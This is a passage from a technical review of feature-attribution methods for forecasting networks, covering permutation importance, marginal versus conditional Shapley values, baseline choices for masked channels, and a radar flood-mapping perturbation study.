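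Their own concern is that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data, whereas a score from unfamiliar inputs also reflects the random seed and the designer's choices. They imagine a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a judgement, an analyst replaces the word with a mask token, which never appeared in that training. Every explanation then depends on an output for the mask that the model did not learn from sentiment data.

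Hase and colleagues also measured how much familiarity with masked inputs matters. They trained a second set of text classifiers on data that included randomly masked inputs, which lowered test accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. On one question-answering dataset, they used random search to look for the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Confidence fell by an average of 55.8 points for the ordinary classifiers and 31.6 for those trained with masked inputs.

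### Why shuffling overrates correlated features

Statisticians have noticed since at least 2007 that permutation importance tends to overrate correlated features in random forests. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, attribute this to extrapolation, meaning prediction outside the region the data cover. Their paper expands the one by Hooker and Mentch cited earlier.

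They start with a case in which shuffling works. For a linear model f(x) = β̂₀ + Σ β̂ⱼxⱼ fitted by least squares, the expected permutation importance of feature j, summed over the samples, is

2β̂ⱼ² Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)².

The formula contains the feature's coefficient and spread but no correlation. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so an unrealistic pair of values produces no unusual behaviour. Without a correlation term, the score also does not reflect redundancy between features. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that if a model uses both of two correlated features, their permutation importance need not shrink as the correlation approaches 1.

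To test more flexible models, Hooker and colleagues simulated data with a known answer. The output was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had a coefficient of 1, and the other five had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All ten features were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only the first two were ever correlated. In each of 50 repetitions, the team generated 2,000 samples and fitted a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units. They then averaged the importance rankings across repetitions.

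With independent features, all three models ranked the features correctly. With a correlation parameter of 0.9 between features 1 and 2, the linear model's ranking stayed the same. The forest and the network ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3, 4 and 5, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2.

A second experiment used a lower coefficient, 0.8, for features 1 and 2 and varied the correlation and the sample size. Their correct average rank was 4, counting from the least important feature. Larger samples removed the error when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the average rank moved closer to 4 as the sample grew from 100 to 5,000 but never fell below 5.

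This can mislead anyone who uses the scores to decide which inputs to drop. Hooker and colleagues describe a procedure that repeatedly discards the lowest-ranked feature. The procedure could keep a group of correlated features that each add little and discard others that predict more.

### How forests and networks go wrong

Hooker and colleagues used a simpler case to find the mechanism. The output is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ has no effect on it but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. As in the scatter plot described earlier, shuffling moves many test points into the two nearly empty corners of a square.

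A decision tree divides the square into boxes and predicts the average output of the training samples in each box. Every box contains some samples, so a box that covers an empty corner must also extend into a region with data. At the point x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.1, the correct output is 0.9. In some trees, the box containing this point also contains samples with high values of both features, and the prediction is about 0.9. In others, it contains samples with low values of both, and the prediction is about 0.1. If the trees are split evenly between these two cases, the forest predicts 0.5. Shuffling x₂ from 0.9 to 0.1 then changes the prediction by 0.4, so x₂ appears important although it has no effect on the correct output.

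This explains how an irrelevant feature gains importance, but not why two correlated features both gain importance when both matter. Hooker and colleagues add that such features carry a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on them more often.

By contrast, the predictions of 100 neural networks trained on data of this kind agreed near the diagonal and spread apart away from it. Permutation importance based on squared error increases with large errors in either direction, so the extra spread can raise the score.

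Zhu and Apley (2025) show how much this spread can matter for a single network in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*. They drew two features with a correlation of about 0.97 and generated the output as x₁ + x₂² plus noise, so the features should be almost equally important. They trained 100 networks, each on a fresh sample of 200 points. For comparison, they included their own method, which takes only small steps from real samples.

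| Method | Mean score, x₁ (standard deviation) | Mean score, x₂ (standard deviation) | Most uneven scores from one network (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.474 (0.130) | 0.513 (0.187) | 0.201, 0.930 |
| Shapley | 0.301 (0.067) | 0.328 (0.132) | 0.689, 0.005 |
| Small steps | 0.288 (0.036) | 0.307 (0.031) | 0.202, 0.379 |

Averaged over 100 networks, the two features have similar Shapley values, as they should. But an analyst usually has only one network, and in the network where the values were most uneven, they would have suggested that x₂ was irrelevant. Some of the variation comes from the different training samples, but the small-step scores varied much less across the same samples.

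Hooker and colleagues treat a fitted model as an estimate of nature, and call a score biased if it differs from the score of the true relationship. They contrast this with a "model audit", which summarises the behaviour of the trained model as it is. Explaining an existing weather network is usually an audit. In an audit, the forest's score correctly describes how the forest responds to shuffled data, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a description of how the forest handles real samples.

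### A rerun in 2026

In their April 2026 paper, Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation with the same three types of model. The forest's scores for the two correlated features rose again, but the neural network's scores stayed close to 0.167, the value that shuffling gives for the true relationship. The two teams used different software, and the second network's predictions evidently continued in nearly straight lines beyond its training data. So networks do not always overrate correlated features, even on the same test.

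Borgonovo and colleagues also calculated the score that features 1 and 2 should receive if the replacement values respect the correlation, which is 0.033, a fifth of the value from free shuffling. Better extrapolation would not remove this difference, because the two scores measure different things. A large difference between a free and a restricted score therefore does not prove extrapolation error.

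Predictions that make no sense are clearer evidence. The team fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of features to the Boston Housing data, a set of 506 entries on house values. The model explained 92% of the variance in test data, more than their network or forest. Freely shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is 84, so the model did much worse than always guessing the average. When the team restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the error rose by 0.72. A second restriction method still gave an increase of 54, so the size of the correction depends on the method.

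SHAP had the same problem. For one house with a value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, the property-tax feature received a SHAP value of 448. One of the predictions used to compute that score was −1000. Another feature, access to highways, had SHAP values as low as −400. The fourth model in the earlier example also produces large scores of opposite sign. Here, they probably come from the product terms, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. An unusual pairing can therefore give an extreme result even if both values are ordinary.

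Borgonovo and colleagues judged that extrapolation had little overall impact for the network and the forest. The network's score for highway access was about 300% higher with free shuffling than with restricted shuffling, but the same two features ranked highest either way. The forest's scores changed least. In the simulation, however, the forest had been the model with inflated scores, so neither type of model is safe from extrapolation in general.

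### When the harm is small

If channels are nearly independent, shuffled data look like real data and the model has to extrapolate little. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, tested random forests on groups of three correlated features. With a correlation of 0.75 within a group, free shuffling gave much higher scores than shuffling that respected the correlation, and it ranked some features wrongly. With a correlation of 0.25, its scores were only slightly higher and its ranking was correct.

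Inputs with a low correlation can still depend on each other, however. Foote and Krizanc also used the sine and cosine of a random angle, the same form as GraphCast's calendar inputs. The two have zero correlation, but shuffling inflated the scores of both.

Additive models, which are sums of separate functions of each feature, are also less vulnerable. Replacing a channel changes only that channel's term, and the training data cover the channel's whole range even if they do not cover every combination of channels. But the data must be able to separate the terms. The fourth model, 11x₁ − 10x₂, is additive, and its scores are still arbitrary. In linear regression with two features, a correlation of ρ multiplies the variance of the estimated coefficients by 1 / (1 − ρ²). For a correlation of 0.9, this factor is about 5, and 2,000 samples with little noise are easily enough to keep the estimates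 precise. For a correlation of 0.9999, it is about 5,000.

The last favourable case is a model that extrapolates well. Zhu and Apley found that, for such a model, free shuffling and Shapley values gave nearly the same rankings as their small-step method. Smoothness alone does not ensure good extrapolation, because the fourth model is perfectly smooth and still extrapolates badly. A model must also have the right slope away from the data, and test scores on real weather cannot confirm that it does.

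These experiments used small tables or text, so they do not show how large the distortion is in a network with hundreds of thousands of inputs. The conditions can still help an analyst decide which channel scores to doubt first. Soil moisture and surface pressure are only loosely related in many places, so masking one of them may do little harm. Masking the temperature at one pressure level is more likely to mislead, because it depends strongly on the temperatures at neighbouring levels and a deep network can combine them non-additively.

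## Deciding what question the attribution should answer

Whether an unrealistic input spoils an attribution depends on what the analyst is trying to learn. People who rank the channels of a weather network usually have one of four questions in mind:

- **Which channels does this function read?** A developer may want to confirm that the output does not depend on a channel the network should ignore.
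- **Which channels carry information about the forecast?** A scientist may want to know which measurements would let someone predict the network's output, whether or not the network uses them directly.
- **What happens if a sensor fails?** An operations team needs to know how wrong the forecast will be tomorrow if a feed stops tonight.
- **What drives the weather itself?** A researcher may hope to learn whether warm seas cause the rain that the network predicts.

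A test of whether a model depends on a channel can use any input, even one that could never occur. If changing only that channel changes the output, the model depends on it. If the output doesn't change, the test is less conclusive, because the model may respond to the channel at other inputs. The size of a change is also less reliable than the fact that one occurred, because the model may be extrapolating.

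### Two ways to define a missing channel

The Shapley formula needs v(S), the forecast when only the channels in S are present. Let R be the remaining channels, x the values on the day the analyst wants to explain, and X a random day from the archive. The marginal value function is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ],

and the conditional value function is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ].

Both keep today's values for the channels in S. The marginal version uses marginal replacement for the other channels and averages the output over all days in the archive. The conditional version uses conditional replacement and averages only over days when the channels in S have today's values. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold".

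### Credit for a channel the model never reads

The two neighbouring temperature levels from earlier are Gaussian with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Suppose both equal 2 today and the model returns channel 1, so f(x) = x₁.

| Channels present | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only | 2 | 2 |
| 2 only | 0 | 1.9 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two versions differ only when channel 2 is present alone. The marginal version then averages channel 1 over all days and gets 0. The conditional version averages it only over days when channel 2 equals 2 and gets 0.95 × 2, or 1.9.

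In the marginal version, channel 1 adds 2 whether it comes first or second, and channel 2 adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 2 and 0. In the conditional version, channel 1 adds 2 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, which averages 1.05. Channel 2 adds 1.9 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages 0.95, so nearly half the credit goes to a channel the model doesn't use.

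For any correlation ρ, the conditional values on this day are 2 − ρ for the channel the model reads and ρ for the one it doesn't. The unread channel gets a quarter of the credit when the correlation is 0.5 and none when the channels are independent.

The split also appears when importance is measured globally, not just for one warm day. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) defines a global score that divides the variance of the model's output in the same conditional way. In this example, this score assigns 55% of the variance to channel 1 and 45% to channel 2.

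Channel 2 gets a value of 0.95 even though removing it while channel 1 is present changes nothing in either version. Removing channel 1 while channel 2 is present lowers the conditional output only from 2 to 1.9. Each channel can almost replace the other, but the Shapley average still gives each about half the credit because it includes the case in which the other channel is missing. Someone deciding whether to give up one feed should look at the effect of removing it while all the others remain.

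The conditional version also gives all four models from the previous section values of 1 and 1, because their two channels are always equal. The arbitrary factor of 10 no longer affects the scores, but the scores are also the same for a model that reads only x₁ and one that reads only x₂.

### The case for intervening

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, object to this kind of credit. In their example, two binary features are always equal and the function returns the first. The second feature, which the function ignores, still has a conditional Shapley value of +¼ or −¼, depending on the input.

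Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation and used the marginal expectation as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectation is the right quantity, and that researchers' attempts to improve the approximation made it worse.

Their argument starts by separating the true features of an object from the numbers that someone feeds into the algorithm. The numbers cause the output, and this holds whatever causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of one number, an analyst should set it and leave the others alone. Observing that channel 1 is high is different, because it also suggests that channel 2 is high, and the expected output then reflects both. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, setting a value is written "do", and

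E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ],

where Y is the output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear functions, using simulated data and smartphone recordings of human movement. They took the true contribution of feature j to be αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), where αⱼ is the feature's coefficient, and the marginal version came closer to it. But this expression is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the test could hardly have favoured the conditional version.

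### The case for respecting dependence

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead want v(S) to be the best guess of the model's output for someone who knows only the features in S. The conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. A forecaster who knows only that channel 2 equals 2 should guess that the model will return 1.9, because a guess of 0 would ignore the value of channel 2.

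In simulations with three correlated features and a linear model, SHAP with its usual independence assumption gave larger errors than every conditional method tested once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten skewed features and a non-linear model, the mean absolute error was 1.18 for the usual method and 0.20 for the best conditional method. These errors were measured against the conditional Shapley value, so the comparison favours conditional methods by construction, just as the other team's comparison favours marginal methods.

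The choice can still reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults and added up the scores of related features. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk most under the conditional method and lowered it most under the usual one.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye and colleagues compared a model's conditional Shapley values with values calculated without that model. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features and calculated Shapley values from these forests' accuracies. These values matched the conditional values of the original forest. Frye and colleagues also show that, as a model approaches the best possible prediction, its conditional values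 come to describe how well each feature predicts the outcome. These results are good evidence that conditional values suit the question about information, at least for accurate models.

Their census experiment distinguishes a network's direct response to a feature from its use of the information that feature carries. They trained a network to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on any direct response to the input for sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal score for sex was zero, but the two networks had similar conditional scores.

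Frye and colleagues see a hidden bias that the marginal score fails to detect. For Janzing and colleagues, a score of zero is correct because changing the sex input no longer changes the output. Both descriptions fit the same network. An auditor checking whether the predictions still follow differences between men and women needs the conditional score, while an engineer deciding whether the sex field can be left blank needs the marginal one.

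Another of their experiments used a model that detects outliers. Each sample had 20 noisy readings of one hidden binary quantity, and in the outliers the first five readings followed the opposite value. The detector made no mistakes. A correct explanation should give those five readings the largest scores, but marginal scores failed to do this for about a quarter of the outliers when noise was low and two-thirds when it was highest. Combining values from different samples breaks the agreement between readings, so the explanation method itself was creating outliers. A weather model that flags faulty observations would be exposed to the same error because it looks for channels that disagree.

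### What each side can answer

Defenders of the marginal version can reply that conditional scores depend on more than the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, using health-survey data on 25,535 people. They then added body mass index, which the model had never received as an input, to the list of features to explain. It received a nonzero conditional score, and the other features' scores shrank, even though the model had not changed.

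Conditional scores also require an estimate of which values occur together. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, found that these scores are highly sensitive to sparse data and sometimes counterintuitive. Sparsity is a serious problem for weather maps because no two days in an archive have identical maps. An analyst must therefore estimate the conditional distribution with a second model, whose errors affect the scores.

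The best reply from the conditional side is the extrapolation problem described in the previous section. Blöbaum and Minorics, two of the three researchers who made the case for intervening, have since accepted much of this point. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) warn that a model's behaviour away from real data can turn marginal scores into "highly misleading explanations". They still propose intervening, but only within the region that the data cover.

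### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. They tested each in a setting where they expected it to do well.

Chen and colleagues used a model that predicts whether borrowers will default as their example for the marginal version. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, so the explanation should be "true to the model". They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average value. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than the conditional ranking, which gave some credit to features that the model hardly used.

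The example for the conditional version used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. A biologist wants to find those 40 genes, not explain one particular model, so the explanation should be "true to the data". The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking.

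Chen and colleagues then replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Marginal scores for this model identified the genes about as well as conditional scores for the Lasso. The conditional calculation had taken six hours, while fitting the new regression took seconds. If the aim is to learn about the data, changing how the model is trained can take less time than changing the attribution method. But this does not help someone who must explain a forecasting network already in service.

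Researchers still disagree about which version is the default. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* described the marginal version as dominant in recent work, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* called the conditional version standard. Gnasso, writing in September, prefers the conditional version for questions about information but says that the two estimate different quantities.

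Users who don't choose between marginal and conditional values get their software's default. According to Gnasso, recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree-based models, use marginal values by default. TreeSHAP's other option follows the paths of the trees and accounts for some of the dependence between inputs, but Frye and colleagues found that its scores roughly tracked the marginal ones, so it is not a substitute for conditional values.

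Sarpong and Commey place this dispute in a wider taxonomy, which classifies additive attribution methods by five choices: the value function, the reference input, the path between reference and input, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing credit back through a network's layers. Methods that make different choices can give different answers without either being wrong. For f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), a comparison with (0, 0) gives each feature half the credit, while a comparison with (1, 0) gives it all to x₂. Sarpong and Commey ask authors who publish Shapley attributions to name the value function. If a weather paper reports only that it "used SHAP", readers can't tell from that which question its scores answer.

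### When a sensor fails

Janzing and colleagues distinguish between true features and the numbers fed to an algorithm, a distinction that fits a broken sensor well. When a weather station fails, the network receives physically impossible numbers even though the air over the station still obeys the laws of physics. Masking can be a realistic test in this case because the network will actually have to process impossible inputs.

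Masking an input realistically simulates a sensor failure only if the mask imitates the fault. For the model x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) from the previous section, writing zero for a missing x₂ raised the output from 2 to 22. If the software instead estimates x₂ from x₁, the model still returns 2 and the failure doesn't show in the output. The result depends on both the model and the software's rule for filling gaps, so an analyst has to find out that rule. A sensor that freezes and keeps sending its last reading needs a different test from one that stops sending data.

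Faults also spread to other channels. If the Texas fog network's sea-temperature feed fails before the software calculates the difference channels, they will all be wrong in a consistent way. Only a fault in the finished sea-temperature channel would produce the contradiction that masking creates. The safest way to run the test is to introduce the fault where it would occur in practice and let the normal processing produce the network's inputs. On a satellite, losing one detector may affect a single band, while losing the instrument removes every band it measures.

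The operations team will also care more about the rise in forecast error than about the change in output, because a large change may be harmless on a day when the original forecast was already wrong. The team should average the error over many days and include the storms where a failure would matter most.

If a feed is lost permanently rather than temporarily, the forecasting centre can retrain the network without that channel, and the new network can learn to rely on the information left in the other channels. A test on the old network may then greatly overstate how much the forecasts will suffer.

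### What drives the weather

Neither marginal nor conditional values describe what would happen if someone changed the atmosphere. Marginal values describe the effect of changing one of the network's inputs, and conditional values describe what can be inferred from that input about the others. For example, a falling barometer often precedes a storm, so a network may make good use of it, but adjusting the barometer would not prevent the storm.

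Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, show how both versions fail when a model has two input features and one influences the other, as sunshine influences ground temperature. If an analyst fixes the sunshine and uses marginal replacement, the ground temperature does not change in response, so the score for sunshine omits the effect of the warming it causes. If the analyst fixes the ground temperature and uses conditional replacement, a warm ground makes strong sunshine more likely, so the score for ground temperature includes the effect of sunshine, even though sunshine is the cause. Sun and colleagues call this second error "causal reversion", and it can occur even when all the inputs are realistic.

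Their solution requires a causal graph, a diagram showing which features directly influence which others, with no loops. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) also builds causal relations between features into the value function. Such a graph is hard to draw for a weather model because wind, pressure and temperature influence one another continuously. An analyst could separate these variables by time step, but many of the influences act in the hours between steps.

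Even with a correct graph, the scores would not measure how the atmosphere behaves. Sun and colleagues say they aim to explain individual predictions, not to estimate causal effects in a population. A more direct way to study the atmosphere is to change the sea temperature in a physics-based model and let its equations adjust the air above.

### What people find clear

Readers of an explanation may have their own preferences. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed explanations from eight Shapley variants to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 case reviews, on financial transactions and public data about credit, income and maternal health. In each review they made a decision, reported their confidence and, if they saw an explanation, rated it as clear or confusing.

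The variant that participants found clearest draws each absent feature independently. This goes further than the marginal version defined above, which takes all absent features from the same real sample. With three absent weather channels, the independent version could combine Monday's humidity with Thursday's pressure and Saturday's wind. The odds that participants called this version clear were 1.52 times the average. The corresponding ratios for the marginal and conditional versions were 1.18 and 1.23, but these estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from the average.

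Conditional explanations raised the odds of higher confidence by a factor of 1.58 compared with no explanation, but they did not improve accuracy, and no other variant reliably did. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may encourage people to trust a model too much.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because the fast approximation the team used for all eight variants was less accurate for the conditional one. For that variant, the top-ranked feature matched the one from a slower reference calculation 63% of the time, compared with 82% for the fully independent variant. Forecasters reading maps may also judge explanations differently from analysts reading bar charts. The study gives a reason to test explanations on their intended readers, though readers can find an explanation clear even when it answers the wrong question.

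### From question to method

| Question | Suitable method | Are impossible inputs a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the function read this channel? | Change the channel alone at many inputs; use marginal Shapley values to divide the output among channels | Not for a yes-or-no answer, but they can distort the size of a score |
| Which channels carry information about the forecast? | Conditional Shapley values, or retraining on subsets of channels if there are few enough | Yes |
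| What happens if a sensor fails? | Reproduce the fault and the software's response, then measure the forecast error | Not if the real fault would produce them |
| What drives the weather itself? | Experiments with a physics-based model, or a causal method with a defensible graph | Yes, and realistic inputs alone are not enough |

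## Choosing what replaces a masked channel

After choosing a question, an analyst still has to put a number in every grid cell of the masked channel. Any number in a temperature, humidity or radar channel describes some weather or some surface, so none represents missing data unless the network saw an explicit "missing" marker during training.

### What zero stands for

Zero is a popular choice because a zero input adds nothing to the sums in the network's first layer, whatever the weights. But the network would compute the same sums if the channel really held zeros, so setting a channel to zero gives it a value rather than removing it. The physical value that zero represents depends on how the variable is scaled. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) lists the scaling for each variable in the European Centre's model.

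| Input channel | Scaling | What zero stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature, wind, pressure | Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | The average |
| Specific humidity, total column water | Divide by the standard deviation only | No water at all |
| Terrain height | Divide by the maximum | Sea level |
| Land–sea mask | None | Open sea |
| Incoming sunlight | None | Night |
| Soil temperature | None | Absolute zero, if the data are in kelvin as in ERA5 |

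Zero is the average only in the first row, where it still describes real conditions. In a wind channel, for example, it means the average wind, not still air. Zeroing one level of air temperature inserts ordinary air, while zeroing one level of humidity inserts air with no water vapour, which never occurs. If humidity gets the higher score, the more extreme replacement may be the reason.

The effect of a zero also depends on where the analyst inserts it. *AICON* (2026) describes a global forecasting model that normalises most variables in its first layer. Inserting a zero after that step sets the temperature to its average, while inserting it in the data file, where temperatures are in kelvin, sets the temperature to absolute zero.

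Zero also means different things in different satellite channels. In the thunderstorm network of *Physical Scales Matter* (2025), it is the channel's average. In the unscaled visible images described in *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026), values close to zero mean night, so setting the channel to zero at noon would darken the visible image while the infrared channels still showed sun-warmed ground. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) adds that zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image and that near-infrared bands always record some radiation.

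### Eight simple replacements

The table describes what happens when an analyst replaces a whole channel.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it keeps | False signal it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | All of the day's values | Nothing | Whatever zero stands for in that channel |
| Channel mean | The day's pattern and its departure from normal | The typical level | The same moderate value everywhere, with no gradients |
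| Channel minimum | All of the day's values | Nothing | An extreme everywhere, such as the coldest storm cloud in an infrared band |
| Class mean | Differences between classes and within them | The typical level of one class | Evidence for that class |
| Noise | The pattern | At most the mean and spread | Jumps between neighbouring cells |
| Blur | Fine detail | The large-scale pattern | Weather without sharp fronts or small storms |
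| Shuffled pixels | The arrangement | Every value, so also the mean and spread | Jumps between neighbours, and values in the wrong places |
| Field from another sample | The day's weather | A realistic map | Another day's weather |

A channel mean can be one number for the whole map or a separate average for each place and date. One global average for surface temperature, about 15 °C, would assign the same mild temperature to the Sahara and Antarctica. An average for each grid cell and calendar day keeps geographic and seasonal differences and removes only the day's departure from normal.

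*Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (2026) reports such a test on a global model called WeatherCraft. In 32 cases, the researchers replaced the starting map of temperature, sea-level pressure or wind with the average for that calendar day. Over forecasts of 1 to 15 days, the error in the replaced variable barely changed, from 2.056 to 2.055 K for temperature and from 5.21 to 5.18 hPa for pressure. The later days have the largest errors and dominate these totals, which hides the effect on the first day. The paper gives a first-day temperature perturbation of 0.78 K, so the small change in total error is not evidence that the model can ignore the maps. The model's first stage also reconstructed part of each missing map, with an error 45% to 77% lower than that of the calendar-day average, so some of the lost information was available from the other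 channels.

A class mean is the average over all pixels of one kind. In medical imaging, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) tests the average of healthy training samples alongside two simpler fills. The results depend on the fill, and the paper finds no clear criterion for choosing a neutral value. For a rainfall network, the equivalent would be the average of all dry pixels, which is evidence of dry weather.

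A fill value can unintentionally favour one class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a classifier that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan, but changes its answer to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are set to zero and the tumour is left visible.

Noise appeals to analysts who don't want to favour any particular value. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, replaced blocks of 9 × 9 pixels with uniform random values and repeated this ten times. They reasoned that a region is highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the classifier's score. But independent noise leaves out realistic replacements, because neighbouring cells in a real temperature map are nearly equal and in noise they almost never are.

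In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) found that noise and constant fills trigger odd behaviour in a network more easily than blur does, because they create sharp contrasts. A constant fill creates them only at the edge of the patch, while noise creates them throughout it.

For photographs, Sarpong and Commey recommend a blurred or average image over zero. In weather data, however, blurring can leave large-scale patterns mostly intact. Fong and Vedaldi used a blur with a standard deviation of up to 10 pixels, which is about 280 km on a 0.25° grid. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ multiplies the amplitude of a wave with wavelength λ by exp(−2π²σ²/λ²). At 280 km, a pattern with a wavelength of 3,000 km would keep 84% of its amplitude, while one with a wavelength of 500 km would keep 0.2%. A low score would then mean that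 the fine detail had little effect, and the channel could still be essential.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) notes the same limit in photographs, where blur leaves much of the true colour. It also uses the opposite edit, shifting the hue without changing edges or texture. Adding 5 K to every cell of a temperature map would be similar, since it changes the level but keeps every gradient.

A good replacement should remove the information and still leave an input that resembles the training data. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) measured both properties for a range of replacements on image classifiers. It measured how unusual an altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. The existing replacements that removed more information also produced more unusual images, and none did well on both measures. When a replacement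 filled the entire image, the classifier still confidently predicted a class in most cases.

### Five replacements in radar images of floods

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) tests how much the choice of replacement changes an explanation when pixel values are physical measurements. The test uses satellite radar images, which are made by sending microwave pulses to the ground and recording the echo. Smooth water reflects most of the pulse away from the satellite and looks dark, while rougher land looks brighter. Clouds barely affect the signal, so radar is useful during floods.

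Their network is a U-Net, a common design that classifies every pixel, here as water or background. They used about 450 hand-labelled Sentinel-1 satellite images of eleven floods, with 60% for training and 20% each for validation and testing. Each image is 512 × 512 pixels and has two channels, VV and VH, which record echoes with different polarisations.

Schlegel and Hänsch replaced one patch at a time and calculated the average fall in the water probability over the rest of the predicted water. A positive score means that the patch supported the prediction. A negative score means that the network was more confident without it. They compared five replacements:

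- the minimum of each channel
- the mean of the background pixels in each channel
- a single random value drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the surrounding pixels
- a patch from another image
- the patch's own pixels in random order

For the last three, they averaged the maps from several random draws.

They also varied the patches, using squares 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, with and without overlap, and superpixels, which are irregular segments that follow outlines in the image. Without overlap, an image contains 4,096 of the smallest squares and 16 of the largest, and each square needs a separate run of the network. Scores grew with patch size because a larger patch removes more of the image, so scores for different sizes are not comparable. Superpixels followed a narrow river better than large squares, which also covered both banks and so gave a single score for the river and banks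 together.

### Where the flood maps disagreed

Schlegel and Hänsch used a deletion test to check whether the maps were correct. They overwrote the patches from most to least relevant and tracked the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and labelled water from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). If a map correctly marks the evidence the network uses, the Dice score should drop early, which keeps the area under the curve fairly small. The test used 44 images without heavy cloud cover.

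| Replacement | Typical relevance map | Result of the deletion test |
|---|---|---|
| Channel minimum | Large, mostly positive scores everywhere, highest on the background | Slow decline; area usually above 0.7 |
| Background mean, random local value, patch from another image | Similar to one another; water supports the prediction in some scenes and counts against it in others | Area about 0.6–0.7 where background ranks first; early drop where water does |
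| Shuffled pixels | High scores along shorelines and narrow rivers | Area near 0.7 in scenes with much water, near 0.3 in the others |

The channel minimum imitates water because water appears as low values in radar images. Replacing a piece of land with the minimum inserts a very dark square that resembles a pond. The square also removes land that the network used for contrast, so the prediction for the real water gets worse and the land receives a high score. Over real water, the minimum removes the natural variation between pixels, which also tends to lower the prediction. As a result, the scores depend little on what was under the patch. In the deletion test, the overlap stayed close to 0.8 until the deletions reached the water, which happened after about 60% to 70% of the patches had been deleted in scenes with much water, and 85% to 95% in two groups of scenes with less.

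Noise caused a similar problem in the deletion test itself. Schlegel and Hänsch first tried the common method of adding Gaussian noise to the deleted patches. The network labelled the noisy patches as water, whatever they had shown before, and no longer detected real water reliably. With only two classes, it had to assign the unfamiliar texture to one of them. The noise therefore added false floods instead of removing evidence, so Schlegel and Hänsch switched to replacing water with the image's average background value and background with its average water value.

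Replacing patches with the background mean gave the clearest reversals. In one group of scenes with a lot of water, water patches counted against the water prediction, and in another group they supported it. Schlegel and Hänsch suggest that this depends on what the replacement covers. Covering a bright, rough spot in a lake can make the rest easier to recognise, while covering clean, dark water removes good evidence. However, the contrast between the groups comes partly from how the researchers formed them, which was by relevance scores from this same replacement as well as the amount and shape of the water.

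The random local value and the borrowed patch gave maps much like those from the background mean. Most pixels in the dataset are background land, so a random draw usually inserts land too. Agreement among the three replacements is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent tests would be.

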